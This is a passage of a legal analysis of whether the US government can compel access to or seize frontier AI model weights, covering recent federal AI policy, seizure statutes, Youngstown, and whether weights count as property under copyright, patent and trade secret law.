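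Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, made such arrangements part of a wider plan. Under the order's Federal Register text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order does not define access, which could mean an account on the developer's service, a visit to its offices or delivery of the model weights.

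The White House finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On August 4 it briefed invited companies on the contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, and that a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined those terms. Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for release. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company's employees may make only limited use of it.

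If the secure environment is on the developer's machines, the review is an inspection. If it belongs to the government, the developer has delivered a copy, and restricting the developer's staff for a month would resemble a short period of exclusive possession. The published accounts do not establish whose environment it is. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release the framework, and in mid-October Conner still listed which models it covers and who may see it as open questions.

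A developer that declines to take part does not violate the order, which disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But the disclaimer covers only what that part of the order authorizes, so it would not stop the president from using section 705. The administration can also press a company in other ways. It required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. Conner calls the framework de facto licensing, which fairly describes the pressure on the largest developers, but a company that refused to take part would still be in a much better legal position than one that defied a license requirement.

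A developer that agrees to give the government access gives up most of its Fourth Amendment objection, at least for uses within the terms it accepted. It also loses the protection of the criminal confidentiality rule in section 705(d), which covers only information that the government obtains under section 705. Other federal laws still restrict officials from revealing trade secrets. The June order mentions intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements, but it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a careful developer would want those requirements in a signed contract.

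The White House continued with voluntary measures in the fall. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported on September 29 that the vice president had praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) described the resulting document as a voluntary path toward self-regulation. By early December, though, the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

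### Bills that would compel access

Several bills in Congress would replace this mixture of requests and pressure with legal duties. The oldest, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is also the one that most clearly covers model weights. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to provide the materials needed for testing, among which the bill lists model weights, code and training data. A company that did not comply could not deploy its system, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if it deployed the system anyway. The bill would also have the department develop options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

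The bill would fill most of the gaps in section 705. Officials would no longer have to argue about whether weights are information, or connect their tests to a rated order. The bill would authorize them to obtain a copy of the weights for evaluation, but it would have to be read much more broadly to let the military use that copy operationally.

The three main proposals of late 2026 rely more on evaluation than on delivery of weights. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It grew out of a June discussion draft that would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption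 of state laws*, 2026). According to a news report on ArcaMax, developers would also have had to describe how they secure unpublished weights. That duty resembles the one in Biden's order, and a company could meet it without showing anyone the weights. Trahan's revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organizations for testing, according to Hashim and colleagues. A developer might then have to open its model to a private evaluator without giving the government a copy. This could reduce the risk of military use, but someone might also steal the weights from the evaluator.

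The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Of the three, this comes closest to compulsory inspection. The power to test a model does not necessarily include the power to inspect its weights, but evaluators working inside a company would be well placed to ask for more access. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

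A developer resisting a demand under current law might cite these bills as evidence that Congress has not yet authorized such demands. Courts give that argument little weight, because members of Congress often propose bills that spell out powers the government already claims. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends on January 3, 2027, will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

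## Seizure under other statutes and under presidential power alone

If the DPA does not authorize a transfer of model weights, the president could look for another statute or claim that the Constitution lets him take the weights without one. The Supreme Court's decision in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) makes the constitutional claim hard to defend. The case also points to a seizure statute that President Truman did not use and that is still in force.

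### Why Truman lost the steel mills

During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. Truman believed a stoppage would immediately endanger the national defense. A few hours before the deadline, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer directed the companies' presidents to stay on as managers for the United States. Truman reported the seizure to Congress twice, and Congress took no action.

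Truman had other options. Title II of the DPA had not yet lapsed, but the government called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". The Selective Service Act of 1948 let him seize a plant that failed to fill a military order, but the government made no effort to use it. The Taft-Hartley Act, a labor law, allowed injunctions that could delay a strike for 80 days. It did not allow seizure, because Congress had rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have authorized it. Truman relied instead on his combined constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief.

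The Court ruled against him, six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's authority had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Black held that the president could not use his command of the armed forces to take private property in order to keep labor disputes from stopping production, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". He added that Congress could authorize such a taking.

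Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president's power is at its greatest, and a challenger carries a heavy burden.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
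3. The action is incompatible with what Congress has expressed or implied. The president's power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only if the matter is beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the lowest category because Congress had already provided ways for the government to seize industrial property, and Truman had used none of them.

### Taking weights without a statute

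If the president sent marshals to copy a developer's weights and cited only his constitutional powers, his lawyers would try to place the seizure in the zone of twilight. They would argue that he has more room to act than Truman had, because Congress has never legislated on the seizure of weights and Title II is no longer in force.

The developer should win that argument. Jackson wrote that Congress had not left "seizure of private property an open field", and he did not ask whether it had considered steel in particular. That is still true, because several laws specify when the government may take over a producer's plant and how it must pay. A president who ignored those conditions would be doing roughly what Truman did when he seized the steel mills.

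The opinions leave some room for a president to act alone in a worse emergency. Justice Harold Burton did not decide what the president could do in an imminent invasion or threatened attack. Justice Tom Clark thought the president could act alone in a grave emergency if Congress had provided no procedure for it. These reservations could matter because three dissenters would have upheld even the steel seizure. They would help a president who ordered a company to shut down a model that was breaking into power stations, but they would be much less help to one who wanted a copy of the weights for the Navy, because acquiring an asset is not necessary to stop an attack.

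Government lawyers might also appeal to past practice. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote in his concurrence that a long, unbroken practice known to Congress can serve as a "gloss" on the president's powers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Venezuela Legal Defense Rests on Youngstown ‘Gloss’ Idea* (2026) reports that the administration used this idea to defend its invasion of Venezuela. But presidents have a much longer record of sending troops abroad than of taking companies' core technology at home. In 1952 the government's main precedent was President Roosevelt's 1941 seizure of an aircraft plant in California, and Jackson found the resemblance superficial.

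The current administration has so far avoided a repeat of the steel case by making deals. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that the administration has taken equity stakes with the companies' consent, such as when it used money from a 2022 law to buy shares in the chipmaker Intel. By November 2026, the government held stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). A stake in an AI developer could give officials considerable influence, but shareholders have no right to take a company's files.

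### Five laws that remain in force

Five laws other than the DPA allow the government to take or use private property, or to restrict its disclosure. None has an expiry date, so all would remain in force if Title I lapsed.

| Law | When it applies | What the government may do | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | A producer refuses or fails to fill a military order | Take over and operate the producer's plant | Fair and just compensation, as rent |
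| Wartime procurement law, 50 U.S.C. 82 | War | Order war material, claim a factory's output or requisition the factory | Just compensation, with half the president's figure paid first if the owner disputes it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), 50 U.S.C. 1702 | Armed hostilities or a foreign attack | Confiscate the property of foreigners who took part | None specified |
| Invention Secrecy Act, 35 U.S.C. 181–188 | A patent application whose disclosure would harm national security | Order secrecy and withhold the patent | Compensation for the secrecy order and for government use |
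| 28 U.S.C. 1498 | Government use of a patented invention or copyrighted work without a license | Continue the use, subject to a suit for money | "Reasonable and entire compensation" |

### Plant seizure under the Selective Service Act

Congress put the plant-seizure power in the 1948 draft law, and it is now in the U.S. Code section titled *Utilization of industry*. The president can use it without a war or a declared emergency. If he decides that national security requires prompt delivery, he may order "articles or materials" whose procurement Congress has authorized "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". He may also place orders for the former Atomic Energy Commission, whose nuclear weapons work is now done by the Energy Department.

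The recipient must give the order whatever precedence the president sets. If it "refuses or fails" to do so, or to deliver the right goods on time, the president may "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility of such person" and have an agency operate it. Clark noted in 1952 that earlier versions covered only a producer that refused. Under the present wording, the president can also seize the plant of a company that tries to comply but misses the deadline. Willful disobedience is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

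The section gives the government more power than Title I does in two ways. First, a facility counts as capable of producing an article if the president determines that it "can be readily converted" to the work, so a developer could not refuse merely because it had never supplied weights. Second, a developer could not refuse over price, because if the two sides fail to agree, the company must still deliver and accept whatever compensation is later found due.

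The section is also narrower in that it covers articles and materials but not services. An order for priority use of a model through the developer's API would probably fall outside it. An order for a copy of the weights is more likely to be covered, though the developer would argue, as it would under Title I, that "articles" and "materials" mean physical goods. The government might therefore find this law easier to use for the weights than for API access, which is the milder demand.

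In 1973, Congress also required the president to notify the armed services committees and wait for 60 days of continuous session before placing an order worth more than $25 million. A final adjournment breaks the count, so if he gave notice in December 2026, he could not place the order before March 2027. The section also lets either house block the order by resolution, but the Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). A court would probably strike down the veto and keep the waiting period.

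### A seized data center and the files inside it

Suppose the Navy wants to buy a copy of a developer's best model for $400 million. The president notifies Congress, waits out the 60 days and places the order, telling the developer, as the law requires, that he is acting under this section. An ordinary rated order under the DPA would not be enough unless it gave the same notice. The developer refuses, and the next morning officials take over its own data center, where the weights are stored.

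If the president seized a data center, a court would probably let officials use whatever they found inside that they needed to fill the order, including the weights. The developer would first object that the president may seize a "plant, mine, or other facility", which is a building with machines in it, while the weights are information. It could point out that Truman's order covered "plants, facilities, and other property", and that Congress did not include "and other property" here. But Congress gave the president power to operate the plant, and officials could not run the developer's model without its weights, just as they could not operate a foundry without its molds.

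It is less clear that officials could take the weights away. The government must pay "rental" for a seized plant, which implies that the owner will get it back, and a copied file cannot usefully be returned. In addition, the president may run the plant only to produce the articles the government requires. If the Navy had ordered some other product, such as engineering designs generated by the model, officials could run the model on site to produce them but would have no good reason to take the weights.

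In this example, though, the article is the copy itself. Officials could say they were operating the facility to produce what the developer had refused to deliver, as they would with artillery shells. A judge might doubt that duplicating a file is "production", but the argument closely follows the structure of the section. The developer would do better to challenge the original order, arguing that weights are not articles or that Congress never authorized their procurement for the armed forces.

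Seizure would also pose practical problems. The files are probably encrypted, and the engineers who hold the keys could resign. The section authorizes the government to take possession of the plant but not to conscript its workers. To retrain the model, or even keep it running, officials would need people who understood it.

The government's position is much weaker if the weights are on a cloud company's servers. The president may take a facility "of such person", meaning the company that refused the order. A developer that leases and runs an entire data center arguably has a facility there. A developer that rents capacity on shared machines has a contract for computing, and the building belongs to a cloud company that has not refused any order.

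The president could send the cloud company its own order. But the company may be unable to decrypt its customer's files, and handing them over could breach its contract. Section 707 of the DPA would not protect it from a suit, because it covers only orders under the DPA, and the Selective Service provision contains no equivalent. If the cloud company refused, the president could try to seize its data center, along with the machines that serve its other customers. A court would want a convincing explanation of how a company that only stores weights is capable of producing them.

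### The wartime procurement law

The U.S. Code also retains a law from the First World War, 50 U.S.C. 82, which is the only one of the five to use the word "requisition". Under the text on FindLaw, the president may, "in time of war", order "ships or war material" and seize a factory equipped to build them for the Navy if its owner refuses. He may require the owner of a factory that makes war material to hand over "the whole or any part of the output". He may also, without waiting for a refusal, "requisition and take over for use or operation by the Government any factory", whether or not the owner has a contract with the government.

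If weights qualify as war material, the power over output would apply directly to a copy of them, since a training run's main output is a set of weights. The definition of war material covers weapons, ammunition and gear for ships and aircraft, and whatever is needed to produce them. A model that steers a drone fits this definition fairly well, because the law counts any form of aircraft as a ship. A general model that also writes marketing text is harder to fit, though the government could stress that engineers use it to design aircraft. The definition of a factory includes a building used for "any process", which could cover a data center.

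The larger obstacle is that there must be a war, and Congress last declared one in 1942. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* notes that courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean a formally declared war. It also found that an authorization to use force does not appear to trigger any standby power automatically. A president in a large undeclared conflict could argue that Congress meant war in the ordinary sense, but he would be taking a considerable legal risk.

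A related provision, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, also applies "when war is imminent". It allows orders for "necessary products or materials" and the seizure of a plant whose owner refuses to supply arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces". The word "products" describes model weights better than "war material" does. But the president can seize only the plant, for a fair rental, so the government would face the same question of how far a plant includes its files.

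### Foreign-owned weights

IEEPA, the statute in the tariff case, lets the president confiscate some foreign property outright. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, when the United States is "engaged in armed hostilities" or has suffered a foreign attack, the president may confiscate the property of any foreign person, organization or country that he determines took part or helped. Congress added this power in October 2001, and President George W. Bush used it in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in American accounts.

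This power does not apply to American developers. The president could use it against a foreign AI company that kept its weights on servers in Virginia if he determined that the company had aided an attack on the United States. The government would then acquire title to the property, and the statute does not provide for compensation.

Another clause is broader. In a declared emergency, it lets the president "direct and compel" the use or transfer of property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". If an American developer has foreign investors, government lawyers might argue that the president can use this clause to make it transfer its weights to the Pentagon.

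The history of IEEPA's wording suggests that the power to "direct and compel" does not let the president acquire property for the government. The Trading with the Enemy Act, an older wartime law still in the U.S. Code, contains almost the same list of verbs, followed by a separate power to vest foreign property in the government. When Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977, it kept the verbs and left out the vesting power. It restored a narrower version only in 2001, for foreigners involved in hostilities or attacks. Neither step makes sense if the president already had that power. A shareholder also does not normally own a piece of the company's assets, though the Treasury Department has read "interest" in property broadly in its sanctions rules.

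### Secrecy orders and unlicensed use

The Invention Secrecy Act is meant to keep technology from the public, not to acquire it. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* lets defense agencies inspect certain patent applications. If an agency concludes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Commissioner of Patents must order the invention kept secret and withhold the patent. An order normally lasts a year, and the agency can have it renewed. An applicant who publishes anyway may lose the invention and any claim against the government.

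An applicant can seek compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the applicant and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 percent of what it considers just. Under *Title 35, §183* of the U.S. Code, an owner who did not ask for payment earlier can sue in the Court of Federal Claims after the patent issues.

A developer can avoid all this by not applying for a patent. If it does apply, perhaps for a new training method, it has to describe the method but is very unlikely to attach a terabyte of weights. An official who read the application might learn how the company trains its models but would not get the models themselves.

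Under the fifth law, the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases*, when the government uses a patented invention without a license, "the owner's remedy shall be by action against the United States" for money. The law treats copyright infringement by the government similarly, and it also covers contractors who act with the government's authorization or consent. An owner therefore can't get an injunction to stop the use. Lawyers often describe the section as letting the government use patents if it pays, although Congress wrote it as a rule about remedies.

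This does not help officials obtain the weights, because the section does not require an owner to deliver anything, but it could matter a great deal once they have them. Suppose a laboratory hosts a developer's model under a license that forbids copying, and makes ten copies for other agencies. If copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful, the developer could sue for compensation but could not use copyright law to have the copies destroyed. The section does not mention trade secrets, so a claim that the government had misused secret information would have to rest on some other law.

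### The nearest thing to a requisition of weights

The wording of the 1917 law comes closest to authorizing seizure of the weights, since it lets the president claim a factory's output or requisition the factory without first placing an order. It is probably unavailable outside a declared war. The closest peacetime option is the Selective Service Act, which the government could plausibly use to obtain a copy of the weights if the developer kept them in its own data center. The president would have to persuade a court that weights are "articles or materials" and that Congress had authorized their procurement for the armed forces, wait 60 days for any order above $25 million, and then find someone who could decrypt the files. Obtaining the weights would be even harder if the developer kept them on rented servers.

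## Whether model weights are property

The Takings Clause protects only private property, so a developer that lost its weights to the government would have to show that it had property rights in them. Their high price does not prove ownership, because a company can profit from things it does not own, such as a head start over its competitors. The developer needs a body of law that gives it rights in the weights, and which one it relies on depends partly on what officials took.

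### The drive, the file and the information

A person who says a company owns its weights might mean the drive that stores them, the file on the drive, or the information in the file. The information is the sequence of numbers, which stays the same however many files record it.

If marshals carry a drive containing model weights out of a developer's office, they have seized a physical object that no court would doubt was the developer's property. When the developer has a backup, the missing hardware costs it a few hundred dollars. If the marshals instead copy the weights onto their own drive, the developer keeps its hardware but loses exclusive control of the information, which is worth far more than the hardware.

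Whether copied code counts as stolen property has also been an issue in criminal cases. In *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), a federal appeals court reversed the conviction of a programmer who had uploaded Goldman Sachs's trading code to a server in Germany before he left the bank. Prosecutors had charged him under a law against moving stolen "goods, wares, or merchandise". The court held that code sent over the internet was none of these, and noted that the bank could still use it. On that reasoning, the charge might have held if he had taken the code on one of the bank's disks. The court was interpreting only that statute, and "property" in the Fifth Amendment is a broader term, but a developer whose weights officials had copied would still have to identify what it owned other than the disk that stored them.

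### Copyright

Software companies use copyright to stop people copying their code, but copyright protects only works with a human author. The leading decision is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed. It pointed out that the Copyright Act refers to an author's death, children, nationality and signature, which make sense only for a person. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

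The ruling leaves open the possibility of copyright in weights. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he built and used the machine, but the court did not decide this point because he raised it too late. The court added that a human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". A developer would argue that this describes its engineers, who chose the data, designed the network and decided which behavior to reward. Photographers can own their pictures even though a camera makes them. The Copyright Act also defines a computer program as instructions used "directly or indirectly" to bring about a result in a computer, and weights arguably meet that definition.

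Henderson and Lemley conclude in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that weights are probably not copyrightable. Engineers set up a training run, but a partly random process determines the billions of numbers it produces, and nobody chooses them individually. The Copyright Office has compared a person prompting an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison also fits a developer training a model. They add that copyright does not cover a process or method of operation, and that weights are in effect a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

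A developer's best reply is to compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. A federal appeals court held in 1983 that copying object code can infringe copyright, even though hardly anyone can read it. But a compiler makes object code by translating a program that a person wrote, and weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

The developer could instead argue that the weights are a compilation of its training data, much as the editor of an anthology can own the selection without owning the poems. Henderson and Lemley doubt that gathering nearly everything available online is creative enough to qualify. The argument would also be hard to reconcile with a company's claim in other cases that its model does not contain copies of the books it was trained on.

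The law could still change. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats the authorship of weights as an open question, and *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that no settled precedent exists, though it considers copyright unlikely. The artist Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to make the Copyright Office register an image he produced with hundreds of prompts. The Office opposes him in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the case was still pending in July, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). A win for Allen would help developers a little by lowering the amount of human control that authorship requires, but it would not answer the objection that weights are functional.

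Other people may hold copyrights in material that a model has memorized. The pre-publication version of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) takes the view that weights can be infringing copies if the model has memorized protected works, according to Mondaq's *US Copyright Office Issues Part 3 Pre-Publication Report on Generative AI*. A government that copied such a model might therefore owe compensation to those copyright holders even if it owed the developer nothing under copyright law.

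A developer without a copyright in its weights can't use 28 U.S.C. 1498 to claim payment for copies of them. The developer may still own the copyright in the software that runs the model, but Henderson and Lemley note that users can usually substitute another program.

### Patents

A patent might cover a new training method or a faster way to run a model, but patents are poorly suited to the weights themselves. Nolan and Fitzgerald's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* lists weight values among the things that could be ineligible for a patent. Courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, and in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025) the Federal Circuit held that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. An inventor must also explain the invention publicly, which would conflict with keeping the weights secret.

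The Takings Clause might not protect even a valid patent. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, cites a 2006 Federal Circuit ruling that patent owners have no constitutional claim when the government infringes their patents, and a 2018 Supreme Court decision that patents are "public franchises" that the executive branch can sometimes cancel.

Both rulings are weaker evidence than they seem. The Federal Circuit vacated its 2006 opinion in 2012 on other grounds. In the 2018 case, *Oil States v. Greene's Energy*, the Supreme Court warned against inferring that patents are not property under the Takings Clause. The uncertainty matters little for weights, since a patent on a training method does not give its owner exclusive rights to the numbers the method produces.

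### Closed weights as trade secrets

Trade secret law gives a developer much firmer ground. Musser considers it the only form of intellectual property law that protects weights. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 defines a trade secret in 18 U.S.C. 1839(3), and the weights of a model that customers can reach only through an API satisfy each part of the definition:

- The Act covers "all forms and types" of business, scientific and technical information. A file of numbers that makes a computer answer questions is technical information.
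- The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret. Federal Bar Council Quarterly (2025) recommends encryption, multifactor authentication, restricted access and narrow licenses, and a large developer would normally use all of these. The measures do not have to be perfect.
- The information must have economic value because others do not know it. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* puts the reported cost of developing ChatGPT-5 at more than $2 billion. A rival with the weights would avoid most of that cost.
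- Others must not be able to work the information out easily by proper means. A customer can query a model all day without learning the numbers inside it.

Trade secret protection does not require a human author. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* notes that AI systems can already generate trade secrets with little or no human involvement, and that disputes over who owns them had not yet arisen when it was written. A developer that trained the model on its own computers would be the natural owner, unless a contract gave the rights to someone else.

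The 2016 Act helps a developer show that it owns something, but does not let it sue officials for carrying out a lawful order. Section 1833 of the same title exempts "any otherwise lawful activity" of a federal agency. A developer that wanted payment for a lawful transfer would normally have to rely on the Takings Clause.

Companies often claim too much as secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that most simply assert trade secrecy, and that nobody can check the claim without some disclosure. In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish high-level information about their training data. Its main argument, according to LawAI, a legal research institute, was that compliance would reveal its trade secrets. A federal court refused a preliminary injunction on March 4 because xAI had not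 shown that the required disclosures threatened any trade secrets, and xAI appealed. A developer defending its weights would have an easier job, because it could identify the exact file by its hash and use access logs to prove that few people had ever opened it.

### *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*

The constitutional protection of trade secrets rests on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). To sell a pesticide, companies had to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit research on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data and guarded them closely because they would have helped its competitors. In 1978, Congress amended the law to let the EPA use one company's data to judge another company's later application, and disclose much of the safety data to the public. Monsanto sued,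 and a trial court barred the agency from applying these provisions.

The Supreme Court held that Monsanto's trade secrets were property under the Takings Clause. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the Constitution protects property interests but does not create them. They come from sources such as state law, and Missouri law recognized trade secrets. He noted that an owner can assign a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that it passes to a trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. The Court had already protected other intangible interests, including liens and contracts. The EPA argued that Congress had overridden Missouri's law, but Blackmun replied that if Congress could override state property law in this way, the Takings Clause would have "lost all vitality".

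Whether the government had taken the property was a separate question, and the Court's answer depended on what federal law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted each set of data.

| Date of submission | What the law provided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise in the pesticide law, though a general criminal statute punished officials for unauthorized disclosure | No taking |
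| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | A company could mark trade secrets, and the EPA could not disclose them or use them for another applicant without consent | A taking if the EPA broke this promise and the company did not receive adequate compensation |
| After September 30, 1978 | Ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients, after which the EPA could use them for others; much of the safety data open to disclosure at any time | No taking |

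The Court reasoned that Monsanto could not reasonably expect secrecy that the law did not guarantee. After 1978 the company knew the terms and kept submitting data because it wanted to sell pesticides. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about public disclosure of the oldest data. She thought a statute that set criminal penalties for officials who disclosed trade secrets gave Monsanto at least as good a reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did. Her objection is strong, but even on her view, that statute probably did not stop an agency from using a secret internally.

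The 1978 law also set up an arbitration scheme. For up to 15 years after a company submitted data, a later applicant that relied on them generally had to offer payment. If the companies could not agree within 90 days, either could start binding arbitration, and a data owner that refused to take part forfeited its claim. Courts could review an award only for fraud or similar misconduct. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to use arbitration before suing the United States for any shortfall. It did not decide whether the scheme was constitutional, because no arbitrator had yet made an award, so Musser slightly overstates the ruling when he writes that the Court "blessed" the system. The Court also held that the trial court should not have blocked the program, since Monsanto could sue for money later.

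In the passage most helpful to AI developers, the Court called the right to exclude others central to a trade secret, and held that once others may use the data, the owner "has lost his property interest". The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data. A developer could quote this to a government lawyer who argued that copying weights does the company no harm because it keeps the original. But the Court was thinking of competitors and the public, so the passage is less helpful against a government laboratory that keeps its copy secret.

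Boyd, writing about health and safety data, says the decision requires compensation when the government appropriates data after explicitly promising to protect them. That is accurate for the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978, but the holding that trade secrets are property does not depend on a promise. The promises mattered because Monsanto had chosen to submit its data in exchange for a registration. A developer under a compulsory order has made no such bargain, though one that submits a model for voluntary federal testing is closer to Monsanto's position. Musser reports that many scholars think the absence of a promise defeats a later claim, while others object that the government cannot make a company give up property to get a license.

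### Objections to treating information as property

Scholars have disagreed about *Monsanto* ever since, and one objection predates the case. In *DuPont v. Masland* (1917), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that courts called trade secrets property as a loose way of describing duties of good faith. On his view, a developer has rights against an employee who betrays its confidence but does not own the information. The Court replied in *Monsanto* that Holmes had found the property question irrelevant to his case and had not denied that the property existed. Trade secret law has also changed since 1917. Under the 2016 Act, an owner can sue a thief or spy with whom it had no relationship.

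Another objection is that the reasoning is partly circular. A trade secret is valuable partly because the law punishes people who steal it, and *Monsanto* made compensation depend on expectations that Congress could change by statute. This is a fair criticism of how the Court decided whether there had been a taking, but a weaker objection to treating trade secrets as property, because legislatures also define the limits of land ownership.

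Critics also worry that companies will use the Constitution to hide dangers from the public. They can point to *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that forced tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* considers trade secrecy a poor way to protect the public interest, even though it may be the only reasonable way to protect source code. The Supreme Court partly anticipated this problem when it wrote that profits lost because a disclosure reveals a product's harmful side effects are not a taking of the trade secret. If federal testers announced that a model readily wrote malware, its developer could not demand compensation for the customers it lost as a result.

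These objections are much stronger for safety research than for weights. People need to know what a pesticide does to groundwater, but they would learn almost nothing about whether a model is safe from a published terabyte of numbers. Lower courts must follow *Monsanto* in any case, and Musser notes that the Supreme Court still cites it favorably.

### Weights as personal property

A developer could also argue that the weights file is personal property, like a car or a share certificate. The most useful case is *Kremen v. Cohen* (2003). Gary Kremen had registered the domain name sex.com, and a con man used a forged letter to persuade the registrar to transfer it to him. Kremen sued the registrar for conversion, the civil wrong of interfering with someone else's property. The registrar argued that a domain name could not be converted because it was intangible.

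The Ninth Circuit ruled for Kremen under California law. It asked whether the interest was precisely defined, whether someone could possess or control it exclusively, and whether the owner had a legitimate claim to that exclusivity. Closed weights do well on all three points, since a hash identifies the file and the developer controls access to it and paid for the training. In *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), New York's highest court likewise allowed a conversion claim over an insurance agent's electronic records after Nationwide shut him out of its computers.

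But Kremen lost his internet address completely and the agent lost access to his records, whereas a developer whose weights the government copies still has them. A California appeals court also limited such claims in *Silvaco v. Intel* (2010), holding that information is not property unless some law makes it so, and that the state's trade secret statute displaces other civil claims based on the theft of a secret. The personal property argument therefore helps a developer most when officials take exclusive possession of the weights, because the developer then loses the use of the file as well as the secret. It could also help when the weights are no longer secret.

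### Published, stolen and leaked weights

Many developers publish weights for anyone to download. Such weights are not secret and probably not subject to copyright, so the government can use them without taking anything from the developer. The license may forbid some uses, but Henderson and Lemley point out that a contract binds only those who agree to it, and that people often repost open models without the original terms. An agency that downloaded one of those copies might never have agreed to the license. The developer still has trade secrets in whatever it held back, such as its training code or a stronger unreleased model.

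Theft alone does not end a trade secret. If a foreign intelligence service steals a developer's weights and keeps them to itself, rival companies still do not have them, and the developer can still claim the secret. If the American government later recovered the stolen copy and ran the model, the developer would have much the same claim as if officials had copied the weights from the developer's own drive.

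A public leak is more serious, because information that becomes generally known stops being a trade secret even if its owner did nothing wrong. After someone leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model in 2023, Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted them. According to Henderson and Lemley, it eventually gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices. But a California appeals court suggested in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004) that a brief or obscure posting might not destroy a secret if the owner acts quickly. A developer could still have a case if its file appeared on a little-known forum for an hour, but probably not after a week of mass downloads.

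The order of events also matters. If the government copies closed weights and hackers later steal and publish its copy, the developer still owned a secret when the government copied the weights. If hackers publish the weights first, there may be no secret left for the government to take.

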